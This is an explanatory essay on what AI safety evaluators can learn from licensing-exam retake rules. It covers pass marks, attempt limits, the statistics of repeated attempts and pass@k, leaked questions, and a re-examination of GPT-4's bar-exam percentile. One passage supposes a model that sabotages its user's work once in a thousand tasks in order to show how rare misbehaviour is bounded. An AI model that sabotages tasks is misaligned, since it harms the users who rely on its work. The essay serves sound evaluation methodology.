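# Retakes, drafts and open books in professional licensing, and what AI safety evaluations can borrow

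## What licence exams and AI safety evaluations are meant to find out

A licence exam is a test that a person must pass before a state or a professional body will let them practise an occupation such as medicine, law or engineering. An AI safety evaluation is a test that a developer, a government institute or an outside group runs on an AI model to learn whether it could or would cause serious harm. Both kinds of test require decisions about how many tries to allow, what help to permit and how long the work may take. Professional examiners have long experience with these decisions, and AI evaluators have little. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in early 2026, described consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as only beginning to emerge. Whether a rule borrowed from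 licence exams helps AI evaluators depends on what each test is for, and the purposes differ even though people speak of "passing" both.

### Pass marks, true scores and the two errors

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025) explain in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* that a licence in the United States usually requires education, supervised experience and one or more exams. The exam should only show that the candidate has at least the minimum competence needed to protect the public. It is not meant to rank competent candidates.

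The pass mark is a matter of judgement. Kane and Kane (2018), writing for the officials who run the bar exam for American lawyers, describe setting it as a balance of harms. If the mark is too low, clients get bad representation. If it is too high, the profession turns away people who could have done the work, and legal help becomes scarcer and more expensive. In medicine, for example, the Step 2 CK paper of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) tests the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced that a committee had raised the pass mark from 214 to 218, so a candidate who scored 215 would have passed on 30 June but failed on 1 July.

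A score is also only a sample. Another set of questions on the same content would have produced a somewhat different number, and specialists in testing call the average over endless such sets, with no learning or forgetting in between, the candidate's true score. The specimen in USMLE's *Step 2 CK Score Report* (2026) shows how much this matters. The imaginary candidate scores 219 and passes by a single point. The report puts the standard error at 8 points, which means that about two thirds of repeat scores would fall between 211 and 227. (True score is a technical idea and has nothing directly to do with bedside skill, a confusion that McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, warn against.)

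This leads to two kinds of error. A false pass is a candidate below the required standard who passes, usually through luck or leaked questions. A false fail is a candidate who meets the standard and fails. Examiners know that some candidates near the pass mark are on the wrong side of it, but not which ones. Far from the pass mark, the problem disappears. In an example from *Challenging the norm* (Schauber and Homer, 2025), the pass mark is 60 out of 100 and a candidate scores 90, so it doesn't matter whether the true score is 88 or 92. Schauber and Homer resampled real medical school exams from Oslo and found that, where few candidates fail, 50 questions were enough to classify about 95% of candidates correctly. The usual statistic for measurement precision would have called for around 100.

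A false pass in medicine puts patients at risk, while a competent student who fails can usually sit the exam again, so Schauber and Homer judge that false passes typically do society more harm. Retakes are meant to correct false fails, but they can also produce many false passes. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, modelled a Heidelberg course in which 147 medical students had to pass two written papers and a practical exam, with two retakes of each. About half of the students below the standard would eventually pass. That estimate assumes that students learn nothing between sittings, which is unfair to them, but it isolates the effect of luck.

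### What an evaluator does to a model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, while an alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to misbehave, whatever it can do. European regulation makes the same distinction. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, says the code lists risks from a model's capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, separately from risks from its propensities, such as lawlessness or misalignment with human intent.

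In the network case, the evaluator builds a mock network in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where nothing real can break, and connects the model to it through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions for the task. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats. One run from a fresh start is an attempt. It ends when the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the most text the evaluator lets it process, counted in word fragments called tokens. The evaluator chooses the sandbox, scaffold and budget, and a different choice can turn a failure into a success. The UK AI Security Institute has measured the effect of larger budgets in its cyber tests. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, lists scaffold design and sandbox configuration among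 the extra difficulties of testing AI agents. NIST's draft apparently treats the scaffold and the limits on tokens, time and cost as settings of the test, since *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a submission from an outside reader, commends it for doing so.

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds, tools or further training. It has no real counterpart in licensing, because a candidate who wants to be a doctor will study, sleep and try hard without the examiner's help. A model may decline a harmful task because its developer trained it to, or fail because the scaffold cut off a command's output halfway. Neither result is strong evidence of what the model could do for a determined user with better tools.

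The results help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. People set these thresholds and have to defend them, as they do with pass marks. Precision also matters most near the threshold, so a model just below it needs a great deal of testing. A model that fails even the easy tasks under generous conditions does not need a precise score.

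### Why the dangerous error changes sides

Reaching the pass mark in a licence exam gives a candidate permission to practise, whereas a model is restricted if it reaches the threshold in a safety evaluation. Most of what can go wrong in borrowing licensing rules comes from overlooking this difference.

In licensing, the main error to avoid is passing a candidate who lacks the required ability. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, success is a warning, and the main error to avoid is missing something the model can do, because the developer then releases it with safeguards meant for a weaker model. A cap on attempts protects patients from a candidate who would have barely passed on the seventh try, but it also hides a dangerous capability that a model would have shown on its seventh try, and an attacker can keep trying.

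False alarms still do harm. They lead to unneeded safeguards that delay useful products and block legitimate users, and people stop heeding warnings after repeated false alarms. But a false alarm is usually easier to catch than a missed danger, because an evaluator can read the log of a surprising success and see whether the model did the task or exploited a fault in the scoring. Even a rare, lucky success often points to a real danger. If a model breaks into a system once in fifty tries, an attacker who can make fifty tries and recognise the one that worked can use the model to break in.

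In an alignment evaluation, a single bad act may matter even among hundreds of clean runs, because a widely used model acts a very large number of times. A model that sabotages its user's work once in a thousand tasks would do so about a thousand times in a million tasks. Its average score of 99.9% good behaviour would be accurate but offer almost no reassurance. The evaluator does have to check that the bad act was real and that the model had not just misread a confusing instruction.

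### How chances add up over repeated attempts

Let p be the chance of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance of failing all k of them is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1), the chance of at least one success is 34% over four attempts and 47% over six. Four is the limit on the US medical exam, and six is the cap that Britain's General Medical Council suggested in a consultation it reviewed in 2011. Each further attempt adds less than the one before (the second adds 9 percentage points, the fifth about 6.6), but the total keeps rising.

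USMLE (2024) puts the typical spread of Step 2 CK scores around a person's true score at about 5 points. If scores follow a normal curve, a borderline candidate with a true score of 213, five points below today's pass mark, would pass about 16% of the time. By the formula, that candidate would have a roughly 50% chance of passing at least once in four sittings, even without learning anything between them.

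Luck accumulates like this because, as Bertola (2024) points out in *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams*, only those who fail sit again, so a lucky early pass is never offset by bad luck on a later attempt. Bertola compares this to a person who rejects a positive COVID test and keeps testing until one is negative. In Bertola's model, plentiful retakes also make it sensible for students who can prepare between attempts to try early with little preparation and hope to pass.

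Real attempts seldom satisfy the two assumptions, partly because people learn. McManus and Ludka studied 70,856 attempts at the first part of the British physicians' membership exam, which one candidate sat 26 times, and found true improvement up to at least the tenth attempt. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four sittings, the chance of passing is 70%, and much of that reflects real improvement. Leaked or recycled material can also raise scores in a way that looks like learning. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* notes that where examiners reuse questions from a bank, a candidate who keeps coming back is increasingly likely to meet old ones. McManus and Ludka conclude that their data give little support for a fixed cap on attempts, but that unlimited attempts are also hard to justify. They would prefer research on how the pass mark should rise with each attempt.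 In the United States, a rising pass mark may face a legal objection, raised by Margolis and colleagues, to holding candidates to unequal standards.

A model that starts afresh each time does not learn between attempts, unless the scaffold carries its notes over. Its p can still vary a great deal from task to task, and the simple formula then overestimates how many tasks it will solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model averages 10% over a set of tasks because it has a 20% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. Four attempts then solve 30% of the tasks on average. Six solve 37%, compared with the 47% that the formula gives, and no number of attempts will take the model past 50%. Applying the formula to an average score is therefore unsafe, and the evaluator has to run repeated attempts on each task.

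Evaluators have one advantage over examiners here, which is that they need not stop at the first success. They can run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for any k up to n. The standard estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten runs, two successes and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs from the ten, and 56 of those choices contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the first formula gives just 67%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, which in a dangerous-capability test is the wrong way to lean. Neither figure deserves much trust on ten runs, however. Two successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and pass@5 could then be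 as low as 12% or as high as 98%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while reliability is the chance that all k do. Reliability is p^k under the same assumptions, and an evaluator can estimate it from n runs with c successes as C(c, k) / C(n, k). If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs, its estimated pass@5 is 100%, since any five of those runs must include a success, but its estimated chance of succeeding five times in a row is 22%.

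The last formula estimates how often a model could still misbehave after an evaluator has watched n trials and seen no bad act. It comes from rearranging the first formula to find the rate p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. That rate is close to 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is about 0.05 when np is about 3. After a hundred clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, and after three hundred, below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one bad act in a thousand takes around 3,000 clean trials, and even then the bound covers only situations like those in the test. The approximation is crude for very small n. With ten clean trials, the exact bound is 26%, while 3/n gives 30%.

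### Validity belongs to a use

Professional testers would say that which of these numbers is right to report depends on what it will be used for. Their common reference in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the national associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). The latest edition is from 2014, though the three bodies have since named a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Its opening chapter, *Validity*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On that definition, it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". For example, a mathematics test may be good evidence for placing a student in a course but poor evidence for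 judging the teacher.

The chapter also describes two ways a score can mislead. A test may omit part of what it claims to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant. An AI evaluation can have both problems. A token budget too small for long tasks keeps the evaluation from measuring a model's ability to complete them, and leaked answers let a model score well from memory instead of by solving the problems.

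Margolis and colleagues follow the psychometrician Michael Kane in splitting the argument for a score into steps, from scoring the answers, to generalising beyond the particular questions, to extrapolating to real work, to the decision itself. The early steps are easier. AI evaluators are now working on the second. In a report on statistical methods, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate how accurate a model would be beyond the benchmarks' own questions. Extrapolation is harder, and licensing will always lack some of the evidence for it, because people who fail never get a licence and so nobody can observe how they would have practised. Voluntary specialist certificates partly get round this, because doctors without them can still practise. Margolis and colleagues cite a finding that certified internists are a fifth as likely to face disciplinary action as uncertified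 ones, although that is a correlation and certified doctors may differ in other ways. With AI, the missing evidence is about models that succeed at a dangerous task, because a developer that responds by keeping such a model behind heavy safeguards will learn little about the harm it would have done without them.

An attempt rule can therefore be valid for one use of a score and invalid for another. Take the model with two successes in ten runs. If an attacker can retry freely and can tell when an attack has worked, pass@k with a large k is the relevant figure, and a single-attempt score of 20% understates the danger. If the first failed attack would alert the defenders, the single-attempt rate is closer to what matters. For a company that wants to let the same model guard its network unattended, the relevant figure is the chance that every attempt succeeds, which is close to zero for five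 attempts in a row. The *Validity* chapter holds that anyone who uses a score in a way the test's developer did not support must supply the evidence for that use. A regulator who treats a published single-attempt score as a ceiling on what attackers can do must therefore show that it is one.

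## The four-attempt limit on the US medical licensing exam

A doctor who wants to practise in the United States normally has to pass three exams, called Steps. Step 1 tests basic science with about 280 multiple-choice questions in a single day. Step 2 CK tests clinical knowledge with about 318. Step 3, which takes two days, tests whether a doctor is ready to work unsupervised, so it adds 13 or 14 cases in which the candidate treats a simulated patient on a computer.

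USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025) bars anyone who has attempted the same Step four times without passing from applying for any Step again. Incomplete attempts count toward the limit, as do attempts at a practical exam that USMLE no longer runs. A candidate may take the same Step at most three times in twelve months, and the fourth attempt must come at least a year after the first and at least six months after the third. This wait gives candidates time to study, though the rules do not require them to.

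Some state medical boards, which issue the licences, accept fewer than four attempts, and many set a deadline for finishing all three Steps. But a board can also sponsor a candidate for a fifth attempt under the policies that USMLE (2024) published in January 2024.

Nobody may retake a Step they have passed, except to meet such a deadline. The Sheriff of Sodium's blog post *Why can’t I re-take USMLE Step 1?* (2019) gives a practical reason. A board can assume that a candidate who fails and then passes has learned what was missing, but it has no easy way to decide what to do with one who passes and then fails, and who might fail another retake too. Yet unless the candidate learned or forgot something between attempts, the two records are the same evidence, one pass and one fail. A candidate who uses the exception before passing Step 3, and fails the retake, can no longer take Step 3.

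### Why the limit fell from six attempts to four

USMLE lowered its limit on attempts from six to four for applications from 1 July 2021. USMLE says its governing committee wanted to protect the integrity of the exam and bring the limit closer to those most state boards already imposed. The committee also saw figures showing that people with more than four attempts seldom finish the Steps, find a training post and get a licence. Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because if most boards turn away candidates with many attempts, few such candidates will get licences, however good they have become.

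A better argument for the limit is its effect on the balance between false passes and false fails. *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, McLachlan's review of retakes in the British general practitioners' exam, reports models by Clauser and colleagues (2006) in which extra retakes reduced false fails but raised the rate of false passes disproportionately. The Step 2 CK candidate from the earlier example, whose true score of 213 is five points below the pass mark, has a 16% chance of passing at each sitting. That candidate would pass by luck about 65% of the time in six attempts, compared with 50% in four. A candidate five points above the pass mark would fail all four only about once in 1,600 times. So if nobody learns between sittings, the fifth and sixth attempts mostly help people who should fail.

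Retakes let more weak candidates pass even when an exam is long and consistent. McLachlan also describes a study by Clauser and Nungester (2001) that simulated a test with a reliability of 0.92, where 1 is perfect consistency. In a single sitting, 20% of the candidates below the standard passed. Two retakes doubled that share, which made the test no better at stopping weak candidates than a single sitting of a test with a reliability of 0.69.

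Doctors who need more attempts to pass are slightly more likely to be disciplined later. Arnhart and colleagues (2021) compared exam attempts with the disciplinary records of 219,018 physicians. Each extra attempt was associated with 7% higher odds of later discipline for Step 1, 9% for Step 2 CK and 11% for Step 3. If boards disciplined 20 in every 1,000 doctors who passed Step 3 on the first attempt, the Step 3 odds imply that they would discipline about 22 in 1,000 of those who needed two attempts and about 27 in 1,000 of those who needed four.

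The link between failed exams and later discipline also doesn't show that a cap would prevent misconduct. Money trouble or poor early training, for instance, could cause both. *The Sky Should Be the Limit* (D'Eon and Kleinheksel, 2022) argues that attempt limits will not reduce disciplinary actions among graduates of US and Canadian schools. British evidence is mixed. McLachlan reports that overseas doctors who needed more attempts at the UK's entry exam were more likely to be censured later, but also that most cases against doctors concern behaviour and attitudes, which a knowledge test hardly measures.

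### Learning and luck in the British physicians' exam

The arithmetic above assumes that a candidate's fourth sitting is another draw from the same distribution. The best evidence against that assumption comes from McManus and Ludka. The British physicians' membership exam dropped its limit on attempts in 1999, so its records from the following decade show what happens when candidates can retake it indefinitely. Of the 10,951 doctors who had passed all three parts, half needed no more than four sittings in total, and one needed 35.

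More candidates will pass by luck alone as the number of sittings grows, so McManus and Ludka looked at marks rather than the number of passes. Luck can help one candidate pass, but it does not raise the average mark of a large group from one sitting to the next.

Simple averages can still be misleading because candidates leave the group when they pass, and some give up, so the group at a sixth sitting differs from the group at the first. The two researchers accounted for this with a multilevel model, which gives each candidate a starting level, a rate of improvement and a ceiling, and treats the remaining variation as chance.

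Regression to the mean can also raise marks on a retake, because many people who have just failed had a bad day and would tend to do better next time without more study. This can be checked on Part 1, a written paper, where the average first mark was about 4 percentage points below the pass mark. Chance alone should pull second marks towards that average, so candidates who had failed by only a point or two should have done slightly worse the second time, but they did better.

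The model describes a candidate's level at the nth attempt as

m − (m − s)e^(b(n − 1)),

where s is the starting level, m is the ceiling and b sets the pace, with a negative b meaning that the candidate approaches the ceiling. For Part 1 the average values were s = −4.6, m = 9.8 and b = −0.32, in percentage points above or below the pass mark. An average candidate therefore starts 4.6 points below, is still 0.7 below at the second sitting, and is about 2 points above at the third and 4 above at the fourth. By the tenth, the gain over the previous sitting is only about a third of a point. A separate estimate, which assumed no particular curve, also found improvement up to the tenth attempt and none that was clear after it. On Part 2, the more advanced written paper, improvement lasted until the fourth attempt, and on the clinical exam with real patients until the sixth.

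That is good evidence that candidates learn on average, but weaker evidence about any one candidate. The ceilings varied widely, with 95% of them between 12.6 points below the pass mark and 32.2 above. If the ceilings follow a normal curve, about a fifth of candidates have one below the pass mark and could pass a further sitting only by luck. The first mark helps predict who these candidates are, but the correlation between starting level and ceiling was only 0.53.

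McManus and Ludka also object to the logic of any fixed limit. Luck starts to help at the second attempt and helps a little more at each later one, with no jump at the fifth or the seventh. Most people who pass on a retake do so at the second or third attempt, too early for a cap to stop those who were lucky. The few people a cap does stop are not a random sample. A cap of six would have stopped 0.9% of the British graduates who eventually passed everything, but 8.1% of those who had apparently trained abroad and were living in Britain.

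### What two retakes did to the errors at Heidelberg

Möltner and colleagues instead left learning out of their calculation for the three-part Heidelberg course and counted the wrong decisions that luck produces. Their results come from a statistical model and 100,000 simulated sets of marks. They are easiest to follow for an imaginary 10,000 students, of whom 232 are below the standard.

| Out of 10,000 students | One sitting of each part | Up to two repeats of each part |
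|---|---|---|
| Below the standard but pass | 40 | 124 |
| Below the standard and fail | 192 | 108 |
| Meet the standard but fail | 340 | 22 |

Allowing repeats raises false passes from 0.40% to 1.24% of all students, but it also corrects most of the false fails. Of the 532 students who fail a single sitting, 340 meet the standard. With repeats, 318 of those 340 pass, and so do 84 more students who are below the standard. That is nearly four correct passes for every extra false pass, so repeats do more harm than good only if a false pass is at least about four times as bad as a false fail. Someone could reasonably hold that in medicine it is. But this is close to the worst case for repeats, because in reality some of the 84 would have studied and earned their pass.

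The exact figures deserve some caution because only seven of the 147 real students failed anything, which gave the model little data on weak candidates. The balance would differ in a licence exam with more of them. Whatever the exact figures, Möltner and colleagues conclude that ordinary exam questions are good at telling most students apart but poor at separating the few near the pass mark. They suggest a follow-up test with questions chosen to separate those few, which would assess doubtful candidates more accurately than a second ordinary exam.

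### Rising pass marks and compulsory retraining

McManus and Ludka think the only rational answer is a pass mark that rises with each attempt, because earlier failures are evidence about a candidate's true score. If two candidates both score 219, one on a first attempt and the other after three failures, the repeater is more likely to have a true score below 218. They would even consider a pass mark that depends on all of a candidate's earlier results, so that someone who had failed badly would need a higher score than someone who had narrowly failed.

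Suppose, as a made-up schedule, that the pass mark for Step 2 CK is 218 at the first attempt, then 220, 222 and 224. If we again assume that nobody learns between attempts, a candidate with a true score of 213 passes within four attempts 26% of the time, down from 50% with a fixed mark. But a candidate with a true score of 220, who deserves to pass, fails all four about 9% of the time, up from 1%. Learning would make such failures less common, since a candidate who gains two points between attempts keeps up with the rising mark.

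McLachlan expects candidates to reject such a scheme as unjust, because a repeater could fail with a score that passes someone else in the same sitting. Averaging a candidate's scores over all sittings raises a similar objection, since people would then fail the current exam because of earlier scores. McLachlan proposes a maximum of four attempts at the general practitioners' exam, then at least one year and preferably two of compulsory, targeted training, and then at most two more attempts, which should be enough for a candidate who has really improved to show it.

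The limit of four attempts in this scheme is a judgement call. McLachlan calls it a reasonable compromise and doubts that the difference between four attempts and six means much. The review also holds that passes after more than four attempts, without retraining, are likely to be false passes. That is hard to reconcile with the steady gains on Part 1 of the physicians' exam. Tiffin and colleagues respond to that evidence in *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* (2017), arguing that higher marks after many sittings count only if the marks still measure what the exam is meant to measure. They too suggest requiring proof of further study and a waiting period before a second series of attempts.

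The proposal's route back for candidates who have reached the limit is the part most worth copying. McManus and Ludka quote a case in the US state of Georgia in which a court condemned a lifetime bar on teachers who had failed six assessments as "arbitrary and capricious", because no further education or experience could lift it. USMLE's limit is close to such a bar, because a doctor who has failed four times can try again only if a state board agrees to sponsor a fifth attempt, even after spending five years improving. Retraining does cost money, about £40,000 for an extra six months for one trainee in British general practice, by an estimate in McLachlan.

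### Questions that candidates have seen before

Examiners reuse questions, partly to compare the difficulty of one sitting with the next. About 30% of the questions in each written paper of the British physicians' exam had appeared before. Some of the improvement up to the tenth attempt might therefore come from candidates recognising old questions rather than knowing more medicine, and the statistical model does not separate the two.

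The experiments that McLachlan reviews suggest that honest repeaters gain little from seeing the same questions again. Raymond and colleagues (2009) randomly gave 541 people who had failed a certification exam for radiographers either the same paper again or a parallel one. Those with the same paper worked faster but scored no higher. Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that repeaters given an identical paper did as badly on its individual questions as before, while those given new questions improved. Failed candidates seldom learn which of their answers were wrong, so they may well repeat their mistakes. On short tests of mental ability, however, an identical second test raised scores almost twice as much as a parallel one in one pooled analysis.

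The greater danger is that candidates pass questions on to other people. USMLE (2024) announced on 31 January that it had found a pattern of irregular results associated with Nepal, which can mean that people had seen secret questions beforehand. It cancelled the passing scores and told the candidates to take new exams to validate them. MDedge's *Judge Won’t Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* gives the number of graduates as 832. In February a federal judge refused to restore the scores during a lawsuit, chiefly because of the risk to patients if the doctors lacked the knowledge their results implied. The same judge dismissed the suit in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025). The two doctors who had sued for discrimination had signed releases, and the judge held that they had not stated a valid claim anyway.

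The attempt limit made the penalty heavier. Under USMLE's special rules for these candidates, a cancelled sitting still counts as one of the four attempts, and so does the new exam. Anyone who fails the new exam must wait three years, and a further failure after that means a permanent ban. USMLE accepts that a doubtful score does not prove cheating, so an innocent candidate could lose an attempt unless an appeal succeeds. The limit could not prevent the problem, because someone who has studied stolen questions can pass at the first sitting. Fewer sittings do leave fewer chances to copy questions, but one sitting is enough to copy them.

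A cap on attempts thus rests on assumptions about chance, learning and memory, and we can't tell from the number of attempts alone which of them produced a pass. McManus and Ludka mention Cha Sa-soon, a South Korean woman who passed the written driving test on her 950th attempt. Chance alone is a very unlikely explanation, because blind guessing would succeed about once in 1.7 million tries and her scores had risen gradually over the years. But driving tests usually draw on a limited stock of questions that anyone can learn by heart, so she may have learned the rules of the road, the answers, or some of each.

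Examiners can write new questions for repeaters so that remembering the old ones doesn't help, and they can make learning more likely by requiring training between attempts. Neither measure requires a limit on attempts. Chance is harder to remove. A limit reduces its effect, as would a more precise exam or a pass mark that rises with each attempt. When an AI model starts afresh each time on tasks that were not in its training data, chance is the only one of the three that can make a later attempt succeed where an earlier one failed.

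## Repeat takers of the bar exam and GPT-4's percentile

Each US state sets its own rules on retaking the bar exam, though many now use the same two-day test, the Uniform Bar Exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE). Most new graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who fail retake it in February, so the two groups of candidates are very different. In 2023, this difference helped make GPT-4's score look far more impressive than it was.

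### No limit, a limit with exceptions and a hard limit

California and New York set no limit on attempts, according to NCBE's *California* (2025) and *New York* (2026). But under New York's *Rules of the State Board of Law Examiners*, anyone who has failed four times may sit only in February, so they get one attempt a year instead of two. The New York State Board of Law Examiners introduced this restriction in December 2024 because the number of July applicants was growing, so its purpose is to manage crowding, not to prevent false passes. The restriction counts only failures in New York, and the state accepts Uniform Bar Exam scores of 266 or more from elsewhere, so a candidate could apparently sit in another state in July instead of waiting until February.

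Texas allows five attempts, but its board can waive the limit. Under the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Waiver Requests*, a candidate must prove either mitigating circumstances and enough new legal learning to make a pass probable, or changes in education, work or personal life that make a pass substantially more likely. The board can require further study, and a candidate must wait two years before asking again. McLachlan proposed a similar route back for British general practitioners, except that Texas does not always require retraining. Three board members decide from the written request alone, so they have to judge whether the candidate has improved without a test.

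Kentucky also limits applicants to five attempts. In June 2024, its Supreme Court denied a petition from an applicant barred from retaking the exam after five failures (Kentucky Supreme Court, 2024). Alabama will have a lifetime limit of five attempts from January 2027, not counting those before July 2026, according to *Rule Changes* (2026) in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner.

### Why fewer people pass in February

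In 2025, 76% of first-time takers nationwide passed the bar exam, compared with 34% of repeaters, according to state counts in The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics Snapshot* (2026). The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026) gives rates of 75% and 29% in New York and 80% and 37% in Texas. First-time takers also did better in Texas, so we can't safely credit the state's limit on attempts for its repeaters' higher pass rate.

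Repeaters made up 61% of takers in February 2025, when 47% of all takers passed, and 19% in July, when 69% passed. In the ABA Journal's *Repeat test-takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026), a tutor objects that an exam most people fail can hardly test minimum competence. But most of the strong candidates are missing from the February group because they passed at earlier sittings. NCBE's head of psychometrics told the magazine that 92% of 2023 law graduates who took a bar exam passed within two years.

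California's results distort the 2025 figures. Its new exam had such serious technical and proctoring problems in February that the state's supreme court adjusted the scoring, and 62% of repeaters passed. Only 12% of repeaters passed in July, probably because many of the stronger ones had already passed. In February 2026, with NCBE's multiple-choice paper restored, the pass rate for all California candidates was 31%, down from 64% a year earlier. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026), repeaters were 63% of that group, a smaller share than usual, so the share of repeaters cannot explain the fall.

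Outside California, repeaters passed at almost the same rate in February 2025 (33%) as in July (32%), which suggests that the February exam was not harder. Yet the overall pass rate was 43% in February, compared with 72% in July. With July's mix of first-timers and repeaters, and February's pass rate for each group, the overall rate would have been 54%. So the larger share of repeaters explains part of the gap, but February's first-timers were also weaker, with 59% passing compared with 81% in July.

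Some of those first-timers were not new to the exam. States count only attempts within their own borders. Outside California, they counted about 6,600 first-timers that February, while NCBE, which tracks people across states, counted about 4,500. Most of the difference is probably people who had already taken the exam in another state.

### How GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that OpenAI gave no source for the bar percentile. NCBE does not publish official percentiles for the exam, and states mostly report only pass rates, because a licence depends on passing and not on rank.

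The score came from a test that Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, which gives the total as 297. They compared GPT-4 mainly with state pass marks, which range from 260 to 273, and with average candidates, who answer about 68% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly. They mentioned the percentile only in passing. Martínez quotes a footnote in an early draft of the paper saying that, on a chart from a recent sitting, GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile.

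A chart from Illinois, whose own exam was then similar to the Uniform Bar Exam, fits that description. It puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but it covers the February 2019 exam. The Illinois chart for July 2018 puts GPT-4's score at about the 68th percentile.

July takers include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers. The estimate assumes that their scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the official first-timer average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Martínez calculated a standard deviation of about 35 points from New York's pass rate and pass mark. Under these assumptions, GPT-4's score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

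The last comparison is with first-timers who passed. About 31 in every 100 fall below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beats 62 of the original 100, so it beats 31 of the 69 who remain, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but the results section gives the 45th, which agrees with this arithmetic.)

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
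| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile in the last row is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, but some of those people would have passed because a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays.

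### Essays, prompts and repeated runs

The score itself is also less certain on the written half, which has six essay questions and two longer tasks based on supplied documents. Two members of the research team, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded GPT-4's answers by comparing them with "good" answers that states publish. Martínez objects that nobody knows what marks those sample answers received. Official graders work from a detailed guide to each question, train beforehand and mark 30 practice essays blind to check that they agree. Katz and colleagues did ask other lawyers to assess a selection of GPT-4's answers, and those assessments were at least as favourable as the team's own.

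GPT-4 also had some help that human candidates do not get. The team found that the model wrote fuller answers when it was given one part of a question at a time, so they split the questions up and lightly reworded the essay parts.

If the written score was 9 points too high, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half. It would still have passed the exam, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark. The claim that GPT-4 passed is therefore much safer than any claim about its rank, which also depends on who else took the exam.

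Repeated runs made little difference to GPT-4's multiple-choice score, because lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out over 200 questions. According to Martínez, the original team tried two prompts at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), ran each combination three times, and averaged the multiple-choice results. Martínez used the same prompts at five temperatures, with five runs of each combination, and got an average of 75.6%. The best of the ten combinations averaged 76.6%.

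Prompts that differed more from each other made a bigger difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% of questions right when it was simply asked to answer, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. That increase would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half. Choosing the best result can also make a model look better than it is. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers gave a headline score of 50.3% for an older model, but that score came from the model's best prompt and settings, and its averages were between 42% and 46%.

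Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and passing the bar exam is no longer a useful test of what the leading models can do. Ten jurisdictions were also due to switch in July 2026 to a new version of the exam that puts more weight on lawyers' skills and less on memory. The old version ends in February 2028.

Reports of a score should include the attempt number and the comparison group. For a person, that means saying whether a 298 came on the first attempt or the fourth, and whether the other candidates were new or had failed before. For a model, it means giving the number of runs and prompts, and saying whether the reported figure is the average or the best. Where a fixed standard exists, such as a pass mark, it is safer to compare the result with that first and add a percentile only if it helps answer a further question.

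### Choosing people to compare with a model

AI evaluators often have to create their own comparison group by recruiting people to attempt the same tasks as the model. These people's results are called a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. It also asks developers to describe the test conditions and the resources people could use, and to report any differences from the model's test. If there is no human baseline, developers are asked to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

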